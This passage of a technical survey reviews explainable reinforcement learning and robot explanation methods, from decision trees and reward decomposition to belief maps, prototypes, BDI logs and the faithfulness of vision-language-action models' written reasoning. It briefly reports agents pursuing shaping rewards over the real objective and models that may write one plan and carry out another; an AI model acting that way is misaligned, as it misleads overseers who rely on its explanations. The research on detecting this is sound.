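### Does a readable policy have to perform worse?

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people facing high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Vos and Verwer cite her arguments that explanations of an opaque model can mislead people because they can't capture everything it does, and that a readable model doesn't have to perform worse.

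One reply is that readable models need readable inputs. A person would learn little from a tree that tests whether a pixel is brighter than 0.4, even though the tree's structure is readable. Delfosse and colleagues assumed that an object detector already existed, and used object descriptions from OCAtari, a tool made for Atari games. Paleja and colleagues gave both their trees and their networks the position and speed of every vehicle on the ring roads. A real car would have to estimate these from its sensors, probably with another neural network.

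The results support Rudin where the inputs have clear meanings and the task is fairly simple. Eight leaves were nearly enough for most of Vos and Verwer's problems, and the driving trees performed about as well as the networks. But in Marton and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, the network did far better than the tree, even though the tree's inputs were named quantities such as speed and angle. This result alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the limits of small trees and how much from the difficulty of training them. When OMDT proves that a tree is the best of its size, any remaining gap is due to keeping the tree small. On the 4 × 4 ice, that gap was only 4% of the improvement over random actions.

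These comparisons are weak evidence about robots that work directly from camera images. SCoBots matched or beat agents that played from pixels on nine Atari games, but Atari objects are much easier to list than those on a street. If the delivery robot has a battery gauge and a reliable obstacle sensor, its company should try a tree before a network. If a network has to find obstacles in a camera image, using a tree to choose the actions would still help engineers investigate an accident, because they could check whether the network missed the obstacle or the tree chose the wrong action.

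### When a tree becomes too large to read

Researchers call a tree *simulatable* if someone can work out its decisions by hand in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each part makes sense on its own. The delivery robot's tree is both. A large tree, such as VIPER's for the half-cheetah, provides local explanations more easily than global ones.

There is no agreed limit on how large a decision tree can be and still be interpretable. Vos and Verwer chose eight leaves but acknowledge that the right number is debatable, while Marton and colleagues describe trees with about 50 nodes as small and interpretable. The maximum number of leaves doubles with each level, from 8 at three levels to 128 at seven. SYMPOL's trees could have up to 255 nodes before pruning removed redundant paths.

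A tree's leaf count can hide much of its complexity. On the multi-lane ring road, an ICCT with 16 leaves and two inputs in each formula had 205 parameters. Another 16-leaf ICCT used every input in its formulas and had 2,189 parameters, but scored slightly lower. On Lunar Lander, however, adding inputs to the formulas improved performance, while adding leaves helped only slightly.

Long rule lists have the same problem. If the rules apply in order, a person reading the twentieth must remember that none of the first nineteen applied. If they are unordered and several can apply at once, the reader instead has to know how the agent combines them.

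### Driving with a tree

Paleja and colleagues' driving tests included two tasks on ring roads, where one car had to smooth the flow of traffic among simulated human drivers. Their claim that ICCTs can outperform other methods by up to 33% comes from the multi-lane ring road and compares the best tree with the average of three neural networks, one of which did very badly. The tree scored only about 3% more than the best network. It was still much simpler, with 205 parameters in the two-input version compared with 3,266 in the best network.

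The researchers also ran a tree on a physical robot car, which shared a figure-of-eight track with 13 others. An online display highlighted the path the tree was following, so observers could see each decision as it happened. The demonstration showed that the controller could run on real hardware, but it didn't test whether people understood the display or drove more safely because of it.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) extends the work to two simulated roads with realistic lane geometry, and again finds performance competitive with neural networks. According to the paper, harder tasks may need trees too large for ordinary users to understand, though experts could still verify them and read parts of them. A steering angle may also mean little to a passenger, even if the tree shows exactly how it was calculated.

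### A navigation policy with fuzzy rules

A *fuzzy* rule can apply to a degree. For example, "if the obstacle is near and the robot is fast, the situation is bad" might apply strongly at half a metre and weakly at two metres. Qin and Zhao (2026) used such rules in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* to train a wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They call the method explainable, but the rules do not select the robot's movements.

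A neural network compresses 90 laser readings and produces two numbers, one for safety and one for efficiency. Another network uses these numbers, the compressed readings and information about the robot and its target to choose a movement. There are fuzzy rules in two other places. The critic combines 600 of them to estimate action values:

Q(s, a) = Σ w̄ₖ yₖ

Here *yₖ* is the value given by rule *k*, and *w̄ₖ* is how strongly the rule applies compared with the others. A separate set of fuzzy rules turns the safety and efficiency numbers into weights for five parts of the reward, including speed, turning and closeness to obstacles.

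The fuzzy critic seems useful for training. The robot first imitated demonstrations, then relied mostly on its own experience. In one comparison, training with a neural critic collapsed after this switch, while training with the fuzzy critic continued to improve. New experience mainly changes the rules that apply to it, so the critic is less likely to lose what it has learned about other situations. After learning four increasingly difficult simulated tasks in turn, the robot succeeded on 100%, 94%, 90% and 89% of attempts, compared with 75%, 43%, 42% and 80% for a simpler baseline. The researchers also report that a real robot reached five targets in an open area and five among obstacles.

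The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Qin and Zhao describe one simulated journey in which the weight on avoiding collisions rose to 0.73 as the robot approached an obstacle, while the penalty for turning fell. The collision-avoidance weight rose to 0.76 near the target, where obstacles were close by. These changes match what a person might expect, but the reward weights affect only training, not the robot's movements while it is driving.

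The movement network receives the safety and efficiency numbers, but it also receives the compressed laser readings and could largely ignore the numbers. In a narrow corridor, a robot that imitated demonstrations throughout training gave high priority to safety, while one that switched to learning from its own experience favoured efficiency. The two robots' success rates followed similar trends. Qin and Zhao preferred the second explanation because it suited the corridor better, but that isn't evidence that it described the robot's decisions more accurately. They could test the explanations' accuracy by fixing the safety number at a high or low value and measuring the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles.

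## Agents that learn their explanations during training

Qin and Zhao's navigation robot produced readable numbers for safety and efficiency, but the network that controlled it could have selected actions without using them. A designer can prevent this by making an agent choose its actions from the readable numbers alone, though the network that computes those numbers can still be opaque.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

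Reward decomposition works this way. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out that many rewards are already sums of meaningful parts. The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2, for example, combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total. With reward decomposition, it receives each part separately and learns an action value for each:

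Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here *c* is a kind of reward, and the sum covers all the kinds. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so the values that people read also determine its choice.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers had divided its reward into delivery, collisions and energy. With an obstacle ahead and a charged battery, its values might be:

| Action | Delivery | Collisions | Energy | Total |
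|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Charge | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

A *reward difference explanation* subtracts one action's values from another's. Compared with Forward, Detour loses 2 on delivery, gains 7 on collisions and loses 1 on energy. Such a list becomes hard to read with a dozen kinds of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which takes two steps:

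1. Add up the chosen action's disadvantages. Then add up its advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed the disadvantages. Detour's disadvantages total 3, and the advantage of 7 on collisions outweighs them by itself.
2. Remove the smallest advantage used in step 1, and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. This shows why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. For Detour, no advantages remain, so the loss of 2 on delivery is enough.

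The robot therefore takes the detour to avoid a collision, and the main drawback is a later delivery. It chooses the detour over charging for a different reason. Detour scores 3 higher than Charge on delivery and 1 lower on energy.

### Keeping the parts consistent

The separate values are useful only if they all describe the same future behaviour. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, updates each part as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that part. For the delivery robot, HRA would calculate the delivery value as if the robot drives on to the customer, and the energy value as if it stands still. The robot could not do both, so the total would be too high.

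Juozapaitis and colleagues' method first finds the action *a⁺* with the highest total in the next state, then uses it to update every part:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

They proved that if the agent keeps its values in a table, tries every action in every state often enough and reduces its learning rate suitably, each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in a small grid world where the researchers could calculate the correct values, their network's estimates came very close to them.

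HRA failed in the same grid world. On the square below a treasure, the agent repeatedly moved into a wall instead of stepping up to collect the treasure. Its separate values showed that it did this because collecting the treasure would end the game, whereas hitting the wall seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold elsewhere within reach. The gold value was calculated as if the agent would then fetch the gold, and the treasure value as if it would then take the treasure.

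Another test used Lunar Lander, where the reward includes penalties for crashing and using fuel, and a bonus for landing. It also includes *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning, based on factors such as speed and distance from the landing pad. Near the pad, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's preferences, although Juozapaitis and colleagues had expected avoiding a crash to matter most.

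They saw this as a warning that the agent was pursuing the shaping rewards instead of the real objective. But the crash values of two actions can also be nearly equal when avoiding crashes matters a great deal to the agent's policy. Each value is calculated as if the agent will act well after the current step, and a good agent can usually avoid a crash whichever engine it fires now. Retraining without the shaping rewards, or with smaller ones, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

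The method also exposed a numerical fault. Some of the HRA agent's values for penalties were large and positive, although these penalties could only be negative. The researchers traced this to their optimiser, which introduced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified. They would probably not have noticed the problem from the total alone.

Some of the work of dividing the reward may now be automatic. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of an agent's reward function and a short description of the system, and prompts it to return the same reward in named parts. An engineer would still have to check that the parts add up to the original reward. If the agent is already trained, someone could run it in a simulator and total each kind of reward. But the agent wouldn't use those totals to choose its actions, so they would be a post-hoc estimate.

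### What action values leave out

An explanation can also describe the situations that an agent's action should lead to. Saulières counts 16 works that explain actions by expected future states and 10 that explain them by expected rewards, many of which use reward decomposition.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that in general nobody can recover these expected states from a trained agent's action values. Their counterexample has three states and two actions:

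| State | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | Go to s₁, reward 0 | Go to s₂, reward 0 |
| s₁ | End, reward 2 | End, reward 1 |
| s₂ | End, reward 1 | End, reward 2 |

The agent can earn 2 by choosing a₀ twice or a₁ twice, so the starting state and both actions available there have a value of 2. These values are the same whether the agent then passes through s₁ or s₂. Likewise, if the delivery robot could reach a customer equally well through a park or along a main road, the value of setting off wouldn't show which route it would take.

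Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can explain an agent's intended outcomes, but their example supports this only when at least two policies are equally good and the observer has only the agent's values. If there is a single best policy and the observer knows how the environment works, the observer can work out the agent's route by following the highest-valued action at each step. If there is a tie, the observer can run the agent in a simulator and see which route it takes.

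A simulator still can't show everything Yau and colleagues are looking for. They trained one agent to play blackjack using a small, fixed set of stored games. It learned to stop taking cards too early because its training had overstated how often another card would eventually take it over 21. Simulating new games would show the true frequency, not the mistaken one behind the agent's choice. This example seems a better argument for recording what an agent learns from, since it doesn't depend on a tie.

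### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues make that record in a *belief map*, which the agent learns alongside its action values. For each state and action, the map estimates how often the agent will later visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. When Q-learning updates a value, the map receives a matching update:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

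*H(s, a)* is a list with one entry for every combination of state and action. The term *1(s, a)* adds one visit to the current combination, and *a⁺* is the action with the highest value in the next state. The formula is the Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot drives down a street for no reward, then hands over a parcel for a reward of 10. All values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. After one trip, the value of handing over is 5, and the map for handing over contains 0.5 of a handover. On the second trip, the value of driving rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and the map for driving now contains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 of a handover. Multiplying this by the reward of 10 gives 2.25, which equals the value of driving.

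Yau and colleagues prove that this match always holds for a table:

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ H(s, a)[j] × R[j]

Here *j* runs over every combination of state and action, and *R[j]* is its reward. Both sides start at zero, and each update mixes old and new information in the same proportions on both, so they stay equal. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, where the result also depends on the dealer's cards, the researchers had to add separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

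Checking a map against the equation can prove that it is wrong but not that it is right, because different maps can give the same value. In the three-state example, a map that passes through s₁ and one that passes through s₂ both give a value of 2. The map is trustworthy because it goes through the same updates as the values. A developer who had stored every update could therefore replay them to build the map after training, but no one could build it from the finished values alone.

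In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the two best actions and found two equally good routes. In another state, the map showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck where it was.

Belief maps grow quickly with the number of states and actions. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of action values has 3,000 entries and the full belief map has 9 million. A neural network can approximate the map, but it starts with random weights, so the proof no longer applies. In the taxi game, neural networks produced maps similar to those from tables but noticeably less sharp. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute an intention to an agent that never had it. They suggest recording a short list of named concepts instead of every state. A chess agent's map might then show that a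 move will probably lead to a pinned knight.

More recent methods describe when an action's expected outcomes will happen. A single action value hides this timing, since a value of 8 might come from one parcel in the next minute or several over the next hour. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, therefore explain an action by a sequence of expected future outcomes. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* breaks down the expected reward by time, which can show when an agent expects a reward and how confident it is of receiving it. Atari agents that were already trained needed some retraining to use this method, but the retraining had little effect on how well they played.

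### Equations for the effects of actions

An *action influence model* explains an action by a chain of causes and effects that ends in a reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, build one in three steps:

1. A person draws a graph that shows which variables influence which others, and under which action.
2. While the agent trains, a regression method uses its stored experience to learn how much each action changes each variable.
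3. To answer a question, a program follows the graph from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links in the chain.

Madumal and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) counts one equation for each combination of action and variable, which would make 36 for this game. However, Madumal and colleagues need equations only where their graph has an arrow.

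If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program follows the chain for each action, using the equations to estimate what would have happened with the barracks, and reports where the two chains differ. Here the agent has one depot and the model's preferred number is three, so the program answers that more depots would help the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings.

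For the delivery robot, an engineer might draw an arrow from Charge to the battery level and another from the battery level to parcels delivered. If asked why it is charging, the robot would answer that a fuller battery will let it deliver more parcels. It would give the same answer even if it had learned to charge because its reward mistakenly favoured standing at the charger. The graph describes how people think the environment works and the equations describe what the actions do, but neither includes the values that led to the choice.

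Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict an agent's next action. For each equation, they compared a variable's predicted next value with its current one, and chose the action that would make the largest difference. These are the results with linear regression:

| Task | Number of actions | Training method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | A2C | 94.7% |
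| Cart-pole | 2 | Policy gradient | 83.8% |
| Mountain car | 3 | DQN | 69.7% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | Double DQN | 68.4% |
| Taxi | 6 | SARSA | 68.2% |
| Bipedal walker | 4 (continuous) | PPO | 56.9% |

The six training methods show that the approach suits many kinds of agent. But the accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the agents took their most common action. If the StarCraft agent spent most of the game doing one thing, a rule that always predicted that action could also score highly. The prediction method also assumes that an agent always takes the action with the largest effect. Which effect is largest depends on the units of measurement, and a careful robot might often make a small adjustment instead.

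In a study with 120 participants, people who saw causal explanations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions better than people who saw none. The explanations were useful, but an explanation can help people predict an agent's actions without describing how the agent chose them.

The agent doesn't use the equations, although they are learned from its training data. Learning them requires only records of states, actions and what happened next, so someone with suitable logs could do it after training. The method is therefore model-agnostic and, in effect, post-hoc. Learning the equations during training helps because the agent is still trying actions it will later avoid.

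### Comparing a situation with examples

A *prototype* is an example that represents a kind of situation. A delivery robot might explain a detour by showing a recorded picture of a parked van that resembles its current camera view. Kenny and colleagues introduced a prototype-based method, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (2023).

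PW-Net starts with a trained agent and keeps most of its network, called the *encoder*, which turns an observation into a list of numbers. It replaces the final layer with a comparison. As Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023) explain in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, people choose the prototypes and decide how much each one counts towards each action. Training adjusts only a set of small layers that prepare the encoder's output for the comparison, so that the wrapper's actions imitate the original agent's. The similarity to a prototype is:

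similarity = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

Here *d* is the distance between the situation and the prototype, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the robot has one prototype per action, all with equal weight, and the squared distances are 0.25 for Detour, 1 for Charge and 4 for Forward. The similarities are about 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, so the robot takes the detour.

Although the agent acts on the comparison, its encoder still determines what counts as similar. The prototype alone doesn't show whether the robot matched its view to the picture of the van because both contain something blocking the pavement or because both have the same shadows.

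The wrapper is also a new policy. Borzillo and colleagues tested PW-Net on Pong, where it chose the same action as the original agent 88.93% of the time and scored 10.72, compared with the original's 11.94. Their own version, which learns its prototypes, agreed slightly less often, at 88.08%, but scored 13.03. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a wrapper explains the original agent accurately.

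In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose the prototypes automatically. They run the agent, record the encoder's output for each state and label it with the action taken. A small network then learns to place states close together if they share an action and far apart if they don't, while preserving the local structure of the data. It also learns a central point for each action, and the nearest recorded state becomes that action's prototype. Vamshi and Yang then train PW-Net with these prototypes fixed.

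| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | PW-Net with automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 |
| Bipedal walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 |
| Humanoid standing up | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 |

Most of these differences are small. For the humanoid, the ordinary PW-Net used the average state for each action as its prototype, and its score was within the margin of error of the new method's. The scores therefore can't show which prototypes explain more. People who compared pictures from Car Racing slightly preferred the hand-picked prototypes for every action except accelerating.

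Automatic selection is most useful where people can't easily choose examples, as with the humanoid's 17 continuous controls. But Vamshi and Yang label each of the humanoid's states by its strongest control, ignoring direction, so a prototype might show which joint the agent is mainly using but not which way it is pushing.

Kenny and colleagues call the PW-Net wrapper "interpretable-by-design", while Vamshi and Yang call it post-hoc. As with a copied decision tree, the label depends on whether it controls the robot or only explains the original network. Either way, PW-Net is model-specific because it needs a neural network with a suitable encoder. *ProtoX* also explains an agent through prototypes, but it trains its own encoder and treats the agent as a black box, so it is post-hoc however it is used.

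### Self-explainable and model-agnostic

| Method | Does the added part determine the action? | Which agents can have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Yes | Any agent that chooses by action values, if its designers divide the reward and train it on the parts |
| Belief map | No | Any agent that learns action values, with a guarantee only for tables |
| Action influence model | No | Any agent with a fixed list of actions, if someone can draw the causal graph |
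| PW-Net | Yes, once installed | Neural networks with a suitable encoder |

Whether a method can be both self-explainable and model-agnostic depends on what it means to work with "any agent". If it means any finished agent, the definitions rule this out, because the method either leaves the agent unchanged and can only explain it post hoc, or changes how the agent chooses its actions and so produces a different agent.

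Reward decomposition is close to model-agnostic if the term means that a method works for agents with any internal structure, because any kind of model can compute the values. But the agent still has to choose its actions by comparing those values.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to many agents that have a separate policy and critic. Dividing the critic's values can show designers what the training encourages. But the policy chooses the actions, and it may not have learned to choose exactly the actions with the highest critic values. The extension therefore loses the original method's main advantage, which is that the explanation has to match the choice.

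Belief maps suit any agent that learns action values and come from the agent's own training, but they fit this combination less well. Deleting the map would not change any of the agent's actions, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed, whereas a mistake in one of the delivery robot's three values would affect the total and might change what the robot does.

Reward decomposition is therefore the clearest example of a method that is both self-explainable and model-agnostic, if "model-agnostic" refers to the agent's architecture and not to how it learns or chooses actions. The retrained Atari agents suggest that a company might add some explanations of this kind without retraining its robots from scratch.

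## Robots and language-model agents that explain themselves in words

Reward decomposition explains an action with a list of numbers, but most people expect to question a robot and get answers in words. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot go to the pantry instead of the fridge. If he asks why, the robot could give a cause, that his brother drank the cold one that morning, or a purpose, that it is leaving him a cold one to take out later. Sakai and Nagai think purposes are particularly important. The robot needs a record of what it took to be true and what it was trying to achieve to give either answer truthfully.

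### Robots with explicit goals and beliefs

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent keeps this information in readable form. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, its desires are outcomes it should bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Sado and colleagues explain that such an agent can log its beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks about an action, a program searches the log and selects which beliefs and goals to report.

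Suppose engineers built the delivery robot this way:

| Time | New belief | Current goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The path is clear | Deliver the parcel | Go forward |
| 10:09 | There is an obstacle ahead | Deliver the parcel | Take a detour |
| 10:15 | The battery is low | Have enough power to deliver | Charge |

If someone asks why the robot went to its charger, the program finds the 10:15 entry and reports the belief that triggered the plan and the goal the plan served. A bystander who has seen the robot change course twice can also use the log to see how the three moves are connected.

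A complete answer can be longer than people want. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) builds its answers from desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences between options. In its example, an agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The method includes the conditions that had to hold for the agent to reach and carry out an action, except those that the agent's own earlier actions brought about. The answer to "Why did you fetch your card?" still contains six items. Asking why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's should narrow the answer.

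A log can't be used to explain something the robot hasn't done yet. For example, if a customer asks why the robot won't deliver to the top floor, the log may have no relevant entry. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) therefore describes an explainer that can trigger the agent's reasoning and check whether the goal is feasible.

These explanations come from the same beliefs and plans that select the action, so a BDI robot is self-explainable at the level of plans. But, as with a readable tree, another system must first interpret the sensor readings, such as the separate software module that turns them into beliefs in *An Abstract Architecture*. If that module is a neural network and misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, the log will show that the robot detoured because of an obstacle, but not why the robot believed there was one.

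A learned controller causes the same problem after the robot has chosen a plan. If a network turns "go forward" into wheel movements and the robot swerves, the log contains only "go forward". In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) argue that deep learning alone is not enough and that robots need an architecture with deeper reasoning. Such an architecture would help with the choice of plan, but engineers would still need other methods to explain the networks that run before and after that choice.

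### A separate explainer for each module

Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, give each part of a robot its own explainer. They tested the idea on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot that helped people in a studio apartment. It had a task planner and four skills:

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each skill |
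| Navigation | A language model reads the filtered navigation logs |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speaking | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time |
| Recommending a pizza | LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most |

When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether a skill failed or the plan was invalid. If so, it uses the explainer for that skill or for the planner. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question. The system needs only information the robot already produces, so engineers can add the system without changing how the robot works. The explanations are therefore post-hoc, and most explainers are specific to one module.

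Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with two alternatives. In one, a single language model received all the logs and other information. In the other, all five explainers answered every question and a language model combined their answers.

The researchers created 20 situations, such as blocking the robot's path or leaving it plugged into its charger. They recorded three versions of each and asked three questions about each recording, which gave 180 explanations per system. Three of the paper's authors rated the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

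| | HEXAR | All five explainers | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

Consulting every explainer usually identified the right cause, but often added a wrong one. When the robot couldn't move because it was charging, HEXAR gave only that reason. The system with all five explainers also reported a nonexistent mistake in the plan.

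The researchers created the faults themselves, so they knew the true causes. This makes the results stronger evidence than asking people whether an explanation sounds right. But the size of HEXAR's advantage depends on the choice of situations. Eight of the 20 involved asking a person for help, where the single language model did especially badly, though it was competitive on the other modules.

The selector chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the planner had left out the step of going to the living room, and the user asked why the robot hadn't gone there. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which didn't have the information to answer. Each test had one intended cause, so the tests didn't include failures that began in one module and appeared in another. For example, a wrong belief about a person's location might appear only as a failure to reach them.

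### Explaining why a task failed

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, also use a causal model, but theirs explains physical failures. One of their tasks was stacking cubes, and the other was dropping spheres into a container. The method has three steps:

1. Run the task many times in simulation and learn a *causal Bayesian network*, a model of how variables such as a cube's position affect the probability of success.
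2. After a failure, search outwards from the failed state, trying the smallest changes first, until the model predicts success.
3. Report the difference between the two states.

One explanation was that the robot had stacked the upper cube too high and too far to the right of the lower one. The method models the task and not the controller, so it is model-agnostic, but it explains only why the cube fell and not why the robot put it there.

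After transfer from simulation to reality, the models were 70% accurate for cubes and 72% accurate for spheres. A wrong prediction can lead to a wrong explanation, because the search might stop at a state that would also have failed or pass over one that would have succeeded.

### Robots that write before they act

In the methods described so far, a program assembles the answer from records or a separate model. A vision-language-action model can produce text itself. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such a model to write out its reasoning before each action. If the instruction is to put a carrot in a red bowl, the text might contain:

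- **Task:** put the carrot in the red bowl.
- **Plan:** move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it.
- **Subtask:** the robot has grasped the carrot, so it should move to the bowl.
- **Movement:** the bowl is to the right, so move right.
- **Positions:** the image coordinates of the gripper and each object.

The model then produces the action, with this text as part of its input.

Zawalski and colleagues generated their training examples automatically from recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Other AI models located the objects and wrote a plan to fit each recording, and a program worked out the movement descriptions from where the arm went over the next four time steps. The robot therefore learned from post-hoc explanations of people's movements. The examples never recorded the operators' actual reasons, though this doesn't make the robot's own text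 false.

The researchers ran 314 trials of each model on a real arm, including tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions:

| Model | Success, familiar camera view | Success, unfamiliar camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained on the same recordings without reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X, a larger model with more training data | 47% | 48% |
| Reasoning about subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
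| Full embodied chain of thought | 66% | 64% |

The text also helped diagnose failures. In one trial, the arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and the text showed that the model had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that the text and actions often matched.

In another test, a person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT used the remark to correct the robot's reasoning, and the robot kept the corrected text for five steps. Success on three difficult tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Models without written reasoning gained less when they received the correction in their instructions. This shows that text can influence the robot, but the correction also gave it new information, so the test doesn't show how much the robot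 normally depends on what it writes.

### Better performance is not enough

Training a robot to write its reasoning might improve its performance even if the text has no effect on its actions. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested this by leaving the reasoning out of some training examples, then running the robot without any written reasoning. On a simulated set of 90 tasks, it succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly as often as a robot that wrote its reasoning before every action, and it ran about three times as fast. Adding meaningless words to give the network more computation didn't help.

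Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the network learns about objects and movements while it is trained to write its reasoning. The text itself may still help, since the robot that wrote its reasoning did best in the researchers' tests on a real arm. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that longer or more explicit reasoning helps only if it is reliable and relevant to the action.

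In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produces the action. They examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after training that rewarded more accurate driving. An annotator compared the models' reasoning in 200 scenes. The later model often drove more accurately even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. This shows that driving accuracy is a poor measure of whether the text is faithful, though it doesn't prove that the text had no effect.

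### Changing the text

A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and see what the robot does. The tester only needs to be able to replace the text before the robot acts, and doesn't need the access to activations that steering a robot through its internal features requires.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each group of ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the image alone doesn't show which task the robot should do. To create misleading text, they replaced the names of objects. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials of each combination and counted success only on the original task:

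| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The robot's own, with the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written in response to the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written in response to the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the main test. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 86.7 points, so the reasoning text affects what the robot does.

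The robot's written reasoning doesn't fully determine its actions. If the robot followed only that reasoning, correct reasoning would have brought success back to about 97%, and wrong reasoning would have made it fail most of the time even with a correct instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would leave a gap of 5–15 points, but the gap was 38 points.

Two details make the exact numbers uncertain. Most of the substituted objects weren't in the scene, so the robot may have had little choice but to rely on the instruction. The researchers also inserted text through a different software process from the one the robot normally uses, and didn't measure how this alone affected success.

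Wrong reasoning mattered much less in three other sets of tasks, where the scene provides more of the information about what to do. It reduced success there by 3.2 to 6.2 points. The same robot's text can therefore matter a lot in one situation and very little in another, although it reads like an explanation in both. The influence of reasoning also varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which the robot model GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction.

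### Explaining before or after the decision

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a strong effect in a driving model. When they replaced its reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its score for choosing navigation commands fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They also measure the text's contribution to individual decisions:

c = log p(d | image, prompt, text) − log p(d | image, prompt, blank text)

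Here *d* is the correct decision and *p* is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the correct decision is Detour, and the delivery robot gives it a probability of 0.9 with its written reasoning and 0.3 when the text is blank. The contribution of the text is log 3, or about 1.1. A value of zero would mean the text made no difference, and a negative value would mean it made the correct decision less likely.

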